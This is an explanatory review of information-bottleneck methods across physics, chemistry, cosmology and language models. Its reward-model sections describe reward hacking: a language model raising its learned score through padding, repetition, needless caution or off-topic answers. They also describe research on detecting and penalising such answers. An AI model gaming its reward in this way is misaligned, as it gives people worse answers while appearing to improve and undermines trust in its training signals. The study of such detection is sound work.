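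The two-coordinate code forms a ring when plotted. The position around the ring gives the angle, and the distance from the centre gives the angular velocity. Neither coordinate is the angle or the velocity on its own, but a physicist could read the plot, and the stable and unstable resting positions appear in the right places. Martini and colleagues call this unexpected, since any smooth one-to-one remapping of the code would carry the same predictive information.

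Not every run succeeded. The table shows the error of a simple probe for the angle over ten training runs.

| Coordinates in the code | Best run | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.62° | 15.79° | 14.79° |
| 8 | 0.17° | 0.20° | 0.03° |

For each setting, Martini and colleagues reported the run with the highest estimated information on test videos, a choice that requires no labels. Locatello and colleagues found no such label-free signal for disentanglement. The eight-coordinate code was far more reliable but harder to visualize. Its two main directions of variation accounted for about 90% of the variance but did not show the ring.

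The compression weight had little to do with the result. Martini and colleagues kept it at 0.01 throughout, in the convention used here (they put 100 on the prediction term), and describe the number of coordinates as the main constraint. Even that constraint may not have been essential, since the eight-coordinate codes still varied in only about two independent ways. The choice of target and the simplicity of the data probably explain most of the result. Clean videos of one pendulum differ only in angle and velocity, so the bottleneck had almost nothing irrelevant to remove, and any accurate description of two frames would be two-dimensional, whether or not it predicted the future.

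### When the noise is easier to predict

A follow-up study, *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026), added irrelevant random noise to pendulum videos and trained the same kind of model on them. When the noise changed in every frame, the probe's error stayed close to that of a network trained directly on the angle. When each video had its own fixed noise pattern, like dust on a lens, the error rose towards the level of random guessing as the noise increased. In a two-coordinate code, the ring broke into clusters, one for each video.

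The model had done well by the standard of its objective. A fixed pattern is perfectly predictable, and it separates the true future from the alternatives in the batch, which all come from other videos. Suppose 1,024 videos each have a distinct pattern. A code that records only the pattern holds 10 bits about the past frames and shares all 10 with the future code, for a score of 10 − 20β. A 10-bit code for the pendulum's state cannot score higher at any β, because it can share at most 10 bits with the future code. Raising β would therefore not have steered the model towards the pendulum.

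Gulati and Nemenman kept the bottleneck weight unchanged, at a level where they say the compression term contributes negligibly, and changed the alternatives to the true future. They drew these from other moments of the same video, which have the same noise pattern, so the noise no longer helps to identify the true future. The error then stayed close to that of the directly trained network, even with strong fixed noise. In effect, the target is now only the information about the future that remains once one knows which video it is.

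The repair works only if each video covers a good part of the pendulum's range of motion. In a companion test with a moving dot, the largest remaining errors came from noise that changed at an intermediate pace. Gulati and Nemenman could diagnose these problems because they knew the angle. A researcher studying an unfamiliar system might mistake tidy clusters for a discovery.

### Molecules and their future states

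In chemistry, the target itself can be uncertain. A simulated molecule spends most of its time in a few long-lived shapes, called metastable states, and moves between them only occasionally. Chemists look for a reaction coordinate, a variable that tracks progress from one state to another. Wang and Tiwary (2020), in *State Predictive Information Bottleneck*, learn one by using the ordinary VIB objective to predict which state the molecule will occupy after a chosen delay. They replace the standard Gaussian prior with a learned mixture that has several peaks, which suits a code that should form separate groups.

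The number of states is usually unknown, so the method revises its own labels:

1. Divide the configurations into more states than seem necessary.
2. Train the network to predict the state after the delay.
3. Relabel each configuration with its most probable future state, and repeat until the labels settle.

The procedure leaves unneeded labels empty. In an artificial landscape with four wells, it started with ten labels and found all four wells at a delay of 0.5 time units, three states at a delay of 2, and two at a delay of 10. The slow transitions in this landscape have timescales of about 1.5, 5.3 and 152 units, so, as theory predicts, wells merged once the delay exceeded the time needed to move between them.

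Wang and Tiwary applied a stricter check to alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that chemists often use as a test case. They estimated the committor, which is the probability that the molecule, starting from a given configuration, reaches one state before the other. At a true transition state, it is one half. They took configurations near the code value that marked the boundary between the two states, ran 50 short simulations from each with random starting velocities, and counted how often the molecule reached each state. The distribution of estimated committors had a single peak near 0.5. A bad coordinate could still have separated the states, but many configurations at its boundary would have had committors near 0 or 1.

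The transition depended on two of the molecule's four twist angles, φ and θ, and hardly at all on a third, ψ. This agrees with earlier work on the molecule. The correct one-dimensional code therefore combines φ and θ.

For a simpler two-well landscape, Wang and Tiwary set β to 0.03, where the curve of prediction loss against rate bends. They used 0.01 for the other systems. They found the two-well results robust as long as β was not too large. The delay determined how many states appeared, so here too the success came mainly from the target. The starting labels also mattered in the two-well case, because the method merged the two wells into one state if the initial boundary lay beyond the bottom of either well.

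### Where heavier compression is the point

A later use of the method relies much more on the weight. Adury and Tiwary (2026), in *SPIBER*, estimate how stable each state is from simulations too short to show how often the molecule visits it. The relevant quantity is the free energy at each code value z,

F(z) = E(z) − T S(z),

where E is the average potential energy of the configurations with that code value, S is their entropy and T is the temperature. Short simulations give a good estimate of E but not of S. If S is the same for every code value, however, it drops out of all comparisons and E is enough.

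Compression is supposed to make S constant. Adury and Tiwary show that as I(X;Z) approaches zero, the variance of the entropy across code values is at most about

I(X;Z) [H(X) − I(X;Z)],

which vanishes too. They therefore chose a high β, and for their first test system they took the highest value before the predictions of the state got worse. This gave 0.1 for a particle moving between two wells and 0.25 for alanine dipeptide, 25 times the weight that Wang and Tiwary had used for the same molecule. In three test systems, the method recovered free energy differences between states to within one unit of thermal energy. Two standard linear methods failed with the same inputs and the same sampling procedure.

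The theorem supports the method less strongly than these results do. A code that distinguishes two equally common states must carry at least 1 bit, so I(X;Z) can't be close to zero in a useful code, and the bound may then be loose. The results also depended on the number of coordinates: for a chain of nine amino acids, four gave better estimates than three, but five obscured the rarer states because the simulated configurations were spread too thinly.

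Familiar variables did not always pass this test. Chemists use the sum of five twist angles to separate the main shapes of the nine-residue chain, but it gave the wrong free energies because many different shapes have the same sum. For alanine dipeptide, the pair ψ and θ failed completely. The right variables therefore depend on the quantity being calculated, and a code that differs from the textbook coordinates is not necessarily a failure.

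An independent group chooses the weight β by automatic search. *Machine-Learned Dynamical Representations for Accelerated RiteWeight Convergence* (2026) fixes the code at five coordinates and tunes β along with six other settings, using a score for how well the code captures slow motions in held-out data. This is practical, but it makes the separate effect of β hard to see.

### A failed recovery

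The state predictive bottleneck did badly in a test with more known factors. Fan, Elhendawy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, generated 30 observed variables from six hidden ones, including a particle's position between two wells, the depth of each well and the height of the barrier. They paired each learned coordinate with a true factor and measured the average correlation. They also checked whether the three coordinates that best distinguished the wells each matched a factor whose behaviour differed between the wells.

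| Method | Average correlation with true factors | Runs with the right top three |
|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | 0.91 | 5 of 5 |
| β-VAE | 0.76 | 0 of 5 |
| Principal components | 0.68 | – |
| State predictive bottleneck | 0.30 | 0 of 5 |

The failure was consistent: across 36 runs, the bottleneck never found the right top three.

Some of this follows from the objective. Training a code to predict which well the particle will occupy does not reward giving well depth and barrier height separate coordinates, and the code should lose whatever does not improve the prediction. The other methods in the table are trained to describe all 30 observed variables, which favors keeping every factor. Fan and colleagues similarly say that the bottleneck's objective does not align with finding these factors.

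The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the bottleneck, since it comes from the developers of a rival method. On simulations of an RNA molecule with two equally common conditions, their version of the bottleneck identified the condition only 64.5% of the time, against 91.2% for MOSAIC. The bottleneck is designed to predict states, so a score this low suggests that it fit the data poorly. Still, the result is a warning that a code built for a scientific purpose can miss most of the variables that generated the data.

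### Dark matter halos

Halos are the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies form. Their density falls with distance from the centre, and cosmologists usually describe this decline with the Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) formula. Its two parameters correspond to the halo's size and its concentration, meaning how tightly the mass gathers at the centre. The formula works poorly beyond the virial radius, the halo's conventional boundary.

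Lucie-Smith, Peiris and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering the building blocks of dark matter halo density profiles*, trained a model they call an interpretable variational encoder on simulated halos, each represented as a cube of about 2.2 million density values. The encoder compresses each cube into a code, and the decoder uses the code and a radius to predict the average density at that radius. The code therefore needs to hold only what distinguishes one halo's profile from another's, and can drop the positions of individual lumps.

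Two coordinates predicted the density profile up to the virial radius about as well as the NFW formula. Using only one gave larger errors, and adding a third brought no significant improvement. The model needed three coordinates to predict the profile out to twice that radius, and a fourth carried almost no information about the density. A follow-up paper, *Explaining dark matter halo density profiles with neural networks* (Lucie-Smith, Peiris and Pontzen, 2023), reported a prediction error of about 5%, again comparable to that of the NFW formula.

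To find out what the coordinates meant, the researchers estimated the mutual information between each one and the density at each radius. They then did the same with the halo's history. The network was given only the present-day density, so the comparison with the past was a fairly independent test.

| Coordinate | Where it is informative about density | Physical quantity it tracks |
|---|---|---|
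| Normalisation | Mainly the inner half of the halo | Present mass |
| Inner shape | The core, and near the virial radius | Early growth and later growth rate |
| Outer shape | Beyond the virial radius | Growth rate over about the last 5 billion years |

The normalisation coordinate shared 2.07 nats of mutual information with the halo's mass, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.99 if the two were jointly Gaussian. The outer-shape coordinate is more interesting because the NFW formula has no equivalent. Lucie-Smith and colleagues conclude that a single number, tied to recent infalling matter, describes an outer region that existing models fit with several parameters.

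The weight had a clearer role here than in the pendulum study. Lucie-Smith and colleagues tried six values of β between 0.0001 and 0.1. Predictions were accurate with small weights, but the coordinates shared information, while large weights separated the coordinates and made the predictions worse. The team started training with a low weight and raised it gradually once the prediction error stopped falling. In the final model, the coordinates shared only about 0.01 nats of information with each other.

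Even these small weights matter, because the prediction loss is the squared error of the base-10 logarithm of density. A 5% error in density contributes only about 0.00045 to the total loss. At β = 0.0001, a code with a KL divergence of 5 nats contributes about the same amount, 0.0005.

All three choices seem to have contributed. The target removed most of the input, the trials with different code sizes showed how many coordinates were necessary, and the weight β kept the coordinates separate. The evidence is strongest for the number of coordinates, since Lucie-Smith and colleagues plotted the errors for each size but described the effect of β only in words. The physics may also have helped, because overall normalisation accounts for much more of the variation in density than the other two factors, and such unequal effects push a diagonal encoder towards one orientation of the code.

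The pattern partly holds for subhaloes, the smaller clumps inside larger haloes. *A deep learning model for the density profiles of subhaloes in IllustrisTNG* (2024) also reports one dominant coordinate and two that carry less information but are necessary for an accurate profile. One of the lesser coordinates mainly describes the outskirts.

### One coordinate, two causes

The inner-shape coordinate is the ambiguous case. It resembles NFW concentration, but it shares less information with concentration than the normalisation coordinate shares with halo size. It also responds to density somewhat further from the centre, and is less strongly linked to early growth than concentration is.

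The coordinate also combines two stages of the halo's history. Lucie-Smith and colleagues checked this by looking at the density at about 0.1 and 0.9 of the virial radius. The inner density was informative about how the halo built up its mass early on and almost unrelated to its later growth rate, while the reverse was true of the outer density. The two regions share a coordinate because, among halos with the same normalisation, those with denser cores tend to be less dense near the edge.

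One number is the efficient choice for predicting the profile. Someone who wants to know why a particular halo has an unusual shape would probably prefer two, one for each period of growth, but nothing in the objective favours that split. The low mutual information between coordinates doesn't reveal the problem, since it shows only that the coordinates aren't redundant.

Measuring one coordinate against one physical quantity can also miss information that appears only in combination, as with the two switches and the lamp. *Deep learning insights into non-universality in the halo mass function* (2024), which applies the same approach to the number of halos of each mass, therefore also uses conditional mutual information. If knowing a third variable makes a coordinate more informative about a quantity, the coordinate and that variable provide more information together than the sum of what each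 provides alone. If it makes the coordinate less informative, some of the information they provide about the quantity is the same.

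## What has been shown in language models and reward models?

Physicists and chemists can compare a code with variables they already know. Nobody has such variables for a language model, so researchers have mostly judged compressed representations of text by how useful they are. Some train a model with a VIB layer, which shows what the bottleneck does. Others measure how much information the internal representations hold in models trained without a bottleneck.

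### A VIB layer in a reward model

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher, and the language model learns to write answers that score well. The score only approximates what people want, so the language model can sometimes raise it without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if people tended to prefer longer answers because they were more detailed, the reward model may have learned to favour length itself, and the language model can raise its score by padding.

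Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, used VIB to filter out such irrelevant features. Their reward model is itself a language model. A linear layer turns its last hidden state into a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of a code, and a small network turns a sample of the code into a score, r. The predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)),

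so a lead of 1 point means 73% and a lead of 2 points means 88%. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l) + β (KL_w + KL_l),

where each KL term compares the code for one answer with a standard Gaussian. Miao and colleagues start from I(X;Z|Y), the quantity that Fischer minimises, but then bound it by I(X;Z) and train an ordinary VIB. The two differ by at most 1 bit, because a choice between two answers carries no more than that.

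They chose β from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the number of coordinates from 32, 64 and 128. The best combination was β = 0.1 with 128 coordinates, judged by how often GPT-4 preferred the answers written after RLHF to those written before it. In a follow-up, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) also chose 0.1. Signs of reward hacking appeared late in training only at weights below 0.1, and the researchers avoided going higher so as not to lose relevant information. The digit classifier did best at weights 10 to 100 times smaller, another sign that the best β differs between models.

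### Did the bottleneck help?

In the clearest test, a simulation, Miao and colleagues replaced human judges with a reward model with 7 billion parameters. This model labelled the training data for smaller reward models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which let them track the "true" reward throughout. With an ordinary reward model, the learned score kept rising late in training while the true reward fell, especially when a quarter of the labels were wrong, whereas with InfoRM both kept rising.

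The follow-up tested reward models built on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On four benchmarks unlike the training data, the bottleneck improved accuracy in all 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. On held-out examples from the training datasets, accuracy changed by −0.4 to +2.4 points. This pattern is consistent with the bottleneck removing features that predict preferences only in the training data.

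The effect on the language models' answers is harder to judge because the comparisons relied on GPT-4's preferences. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM-trained model's answers to requests for help in 54.5% of comparisons and the ordinary model's in 12.0%, with ties in the rest. A stronger baseline adds the usual defence against reward hacking, which penalises the language model for moving its word probabilities away from their starting values. The table shows InfoRM's wins and losses in the follow-up, on prompts that test harmlessness. The last column gives results with an added penalty on unusual codes, explained below.

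| Language model | InfoRM against ordinary reward model | InfoRM against ordinary model with usual penalty | InfoRM with code penalty against ordinary model with usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 63.6% to 7.6% | 34.9% to 28.4% | 42.8% to 16.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.6% to 9.5% | 37.6% to 32.9% | 45.2% to 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.7% to 5.9% | 29.7% to 37.8% | 33.9% to 27.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 69.2% to 6.5% | 25.1% to 27.3% | 42.1% to 18.8% |

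On these prompts, the bottleneck alone was far better than no defence but only about as good as the usual defence, and with two of the four models it lost to the usual defence more often than it won. On requests for help, it beat the usual defence in 62% to 71% of comparisons and lost at most 15%.

### Detecting reward hacking from the code

Miao and colleagues also noticed that hacked answers tended to have unusual codes. They identified hacked answers by asking GPT-4 to flag any that were very repetitive, needlessly cautious or off topic. They built an index of how far the codes had moved during RLHF. It groups the new answers into clusters, measures the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from before RLHF, and adds up the distances, weighted by cluster size. With an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 of training on requests for help.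 They proposed stopping training when the index changes by more than ten times its average earlier change.

The follow-up replaced the clusters with the Mahalanobis distance, D, given by

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the codes from before RLHF. This distance takes into account how much normal answers vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a shift of 1 counts as half a standard deviation in the first and ten in the second.

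If the normal codes are Gaussian with 128 coordinates, D² averages 128 and exceeds about 168 for 1% of them. Miao and colleagues flag answers whose D² is above such a cut-off and use the share flagged to measure reward hacking. They also filter the codes to make them closer to Gaussian and apply a further mapping, so the actual false alarm rate may differ from 1%. Answers that GPT-4 labelled as hacked were outliers by this measure in all four language models and across 15 datasets. Euclidean distance did not separate them well from normal answers, which suggests that hacked answers differ mainly in directions where normal answers vary little.

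The code penalty in the table subtracts 0.1 × D from the reward. Miao and colleagues justify it as caution about unfamiliar answers. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the coordinates, θᵀz, the codes are centred on zero, and the preference data determine the weights only to within an ellipsoid around an estimate θ̂. The lowest score compatible with the data is then

θ̂ᵀz − c √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z),

which is the estimated score minus a multiple of the distance. The argument is only approximate for InfoRM, whose decoder is nonlinear. It also treats preferred and rejected answers as draws from the same distribution, although the reward model's job is to tell them apart.

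Adding the penalty reduced the share of flagged answers, but this is weak evidence that it reduced reward hacking, because the penalty directly targets the distance used to flag answers. The better GPT-4 results are more informative, although GPT-4 also supplied the labels for hacked answers.

### Is the reward model's code interpretable?

The detector's success doesn't show that the coordinates are individually interpretable. If one replaces every code z with Az, for any invertible matrix A, the mean becomes Aμ, the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, and D stays the same. The Mahalanobis detector would therefore work equally well if each coordinate were a mixture of politeness, length and accuracy.

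The objective doesn't favor readable coordinates either. Predicting a preference requires only the difference between two scores, so a code with one coordinate, the score itself, would be enough. Like the code that recorded only whether the lamp was lit, it wouldn't explain anything to a person reading it. It would also be poor at detecting hacked answers, because good and hacked answers can both score highly. The detector therefore probably relies on information that an ideal bottleneck would have removed.

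It is also unclear how much the detector depends on compression. Hacked answers appeared as outliers at every β that Miao and colleagues examined. In the larger hidden state of an ordinary reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking, but that model lacks the noise and the small code as well as the compression penalty. Training the same 128-coordinate layer with β = 0 would help separate these effects.

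Language models trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers and refused fewer harmless requests, so length and caution probably had less influence on the score. This is some indirect evidence about what the code leaves out. A probe for answer length, like the probes for the pendulum's angle, would test whether the code had lost that information or the decoder had stopped using it.

### Language-model training as compression

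Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, argue that ordinary language-model training is a form of lossy compression. The models they study learn to predict text, with no penalty on information and so no bottleneck weight to vary. To estimate information in such large models, they use a method called soft entropy:

1. Scale each internal vector to length 1.
2. Compare it with a fixed set of random directions, and turn the similarities into probabilities that sum to 1.
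3. Average these probabilities over all tokens (words or parts of words) in the sample, and compute the entropy of the average.
4. Do the same separately for each label, such as every occurrence of the token "river", and subtract the average of those entropies from the total.

They average the result over layers and divide by the largest possible entropy, so it is a fraction, not a number of bits. In effect, the method measures the information left after replacing each vector with a random draw from the directions. The data processing inequality implies that the vector itself can hold much more information.

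In the simplest version, X is the current token and Y is the next one. Conklin and colleagues call a model optimally compressed when I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Z), and use the ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z) to measure how close a model comes to this. They acknowledge that the line I(Z;Y) = I(X;Z) is generally a looser bound than the true information curve. Using single tokens adds another problem, because the data processing inequality guarantees a ratio of at most 1 only when X is the whole input, and these vectors also hold information about earlier tokens. A ratio near 1 therefore doesn't prove that a model has reached the best possible trade-off.

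The main example is OLMo2 7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. On 10,000 samples of web text, information about the next token rose first. Once the prediction loss began to level off, information about the next token held steady and information about the current token fell, so the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion-parameter version followed a similar path, but the 1-billion-parameter version drifted slowly away from the line in the later phase. When the labels were sequences of three or four tokens, both kinds of information fell.

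In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky predicted a fitting phase followed by a compression phase. Researchers studying small networks later questioned how widely the compression phase occurs and whether good generalisation requires it. The OLMo2 results extend the evidence to much larger models, but they don't establish whether compression causes better predictions.

### What the correlation of 0.76 measures

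Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 open models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

| Quantity measured in the model | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the next token | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of next-token to current-token information | 0.52 |
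| Information about human preference | 0.76 |

The 0.76 comes from a different dataset, in which people had marked one of two answers as preferred. It measures how much information the internal vectors contain about which answer was preferred, not how well a model is compressed. Any feature that distinguishes preferred answers from the others contributes to it. If preferred answers were usually longer, information about length would raise the figure, even though length is the kind of feature that InfoRM tries to remove.

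The correlation for compression itself is still substantial, at 0.52. However, models in the same family share training data and methods, so there are effectively fewer than 47 independent cases. A better training recipe could also improve both the ratio and the benchmark scores without one causing the other. The ratio predicted results in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge but not in following instructions, which preference information predicted. In two families, fine-tuning after the main training could increase preference information while barely changing information about the input. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the main training determines the overall compression and later training edits what the compressed representations contain.

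### Extra information in the output scores

A model's outputs can reveal more than its answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models for a one-word answer to whether an image contained a particular object. Before choosing a word, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If the output were an ideal bottleneck for this question, the logits would contain only information relevant to answering "yes" or "no".

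They trained linear probes to recover other facts about the image from the scores and from the model's internal layers. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes of simple objects. The first two columns show accuracy for the object in the question, and the last shows the average error in counting the other objects.

| What the probe received | Colour | Size | Counting error |
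|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Top two scores | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About 30 to 40 top scores | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Twice as many scores | 85% | 81% | 1.27 |
| Best internal layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |

Probes could recover little about these facts from the top two scores, which correspond to "yes" and "no", but a lot from a few dozen scores. The colour result is less surprising because the question often named the colour, but probes also recovered properties that the question left out, though less accurately. In ordinary photographs, about 13 scores per layer were enough to detect with 92% accuracy whether a person was present when the question was about something else, compared with 50% for guessing.

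This information could leak to users, because many commercial services reveal the 20 highest scores for each token. With only those scores, accuracy in the artificial scenes fell to at most 48% for colour and 67% for size, still well above chance. In two tests, 100 queries were enough to train a probe that did better than guessing, and performance began to level off at about 5,000 queries.

### How both results can be true

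A model can be close to optimal by Conklin and colleagues' measure and still hold a lot of surplus information by Fedzechkina and colleagues' measure. The two studies use different models and, more importantly, different targets. The colour of a sphere may be irrelevant to a yes-or-no question but essential to the user's next one. A general-purpose model has to handle questions that can't be predicted, so keeping the colour in its internal layers can help. Fedzechkina and colleagues also note that transformers, the usual design for language models, add each layer's output to its input, which tends to preserve information.

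The inputs also differ. When X is the current token, facts about an image count towards I(X;Z) only if they are related to that token. Soft entropy also blurs each vector, so it can miss small but consistent differences between vectors that a probe can detect.

Even with the same model, input and target, a representation with a high ratio could still hold information about the input that is unrelated to the target. If it held 30 bits about the input and 27 bits about the target, the ratio would be 0.9, and the other 3 bits would be enough to identify one of the eight colours in the artificial scenes.

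Neither result shows that individual coordinates have a human meaning. Soft entropy uses directions drawn uniformly at random, so rotating every vector leaves the expected estimate unchanged. A linear probe combines many coordinates and can undo a rotation. Each output score already has a name, the token it belongs to. Yet the size of a sphere can be read from a combination of dozens of scores for other words, much as a named concept unit can leak information about something else.

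All of the evidence from these four studies comes from open models, and most of it from small ones. None of the studies trained a bottleneck in a leading commercial model or measured the information inside one. The trained bottlenecks are in reward models with at most 8 billion parameters, and Miao and colleagues describe much larger models as unexplored. The detailed training paths cover models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the vision-language models have 7 to 11 billion. All four studies relied on automatic measures or GPT-4's judgements, and none asked people to interpret the representations.
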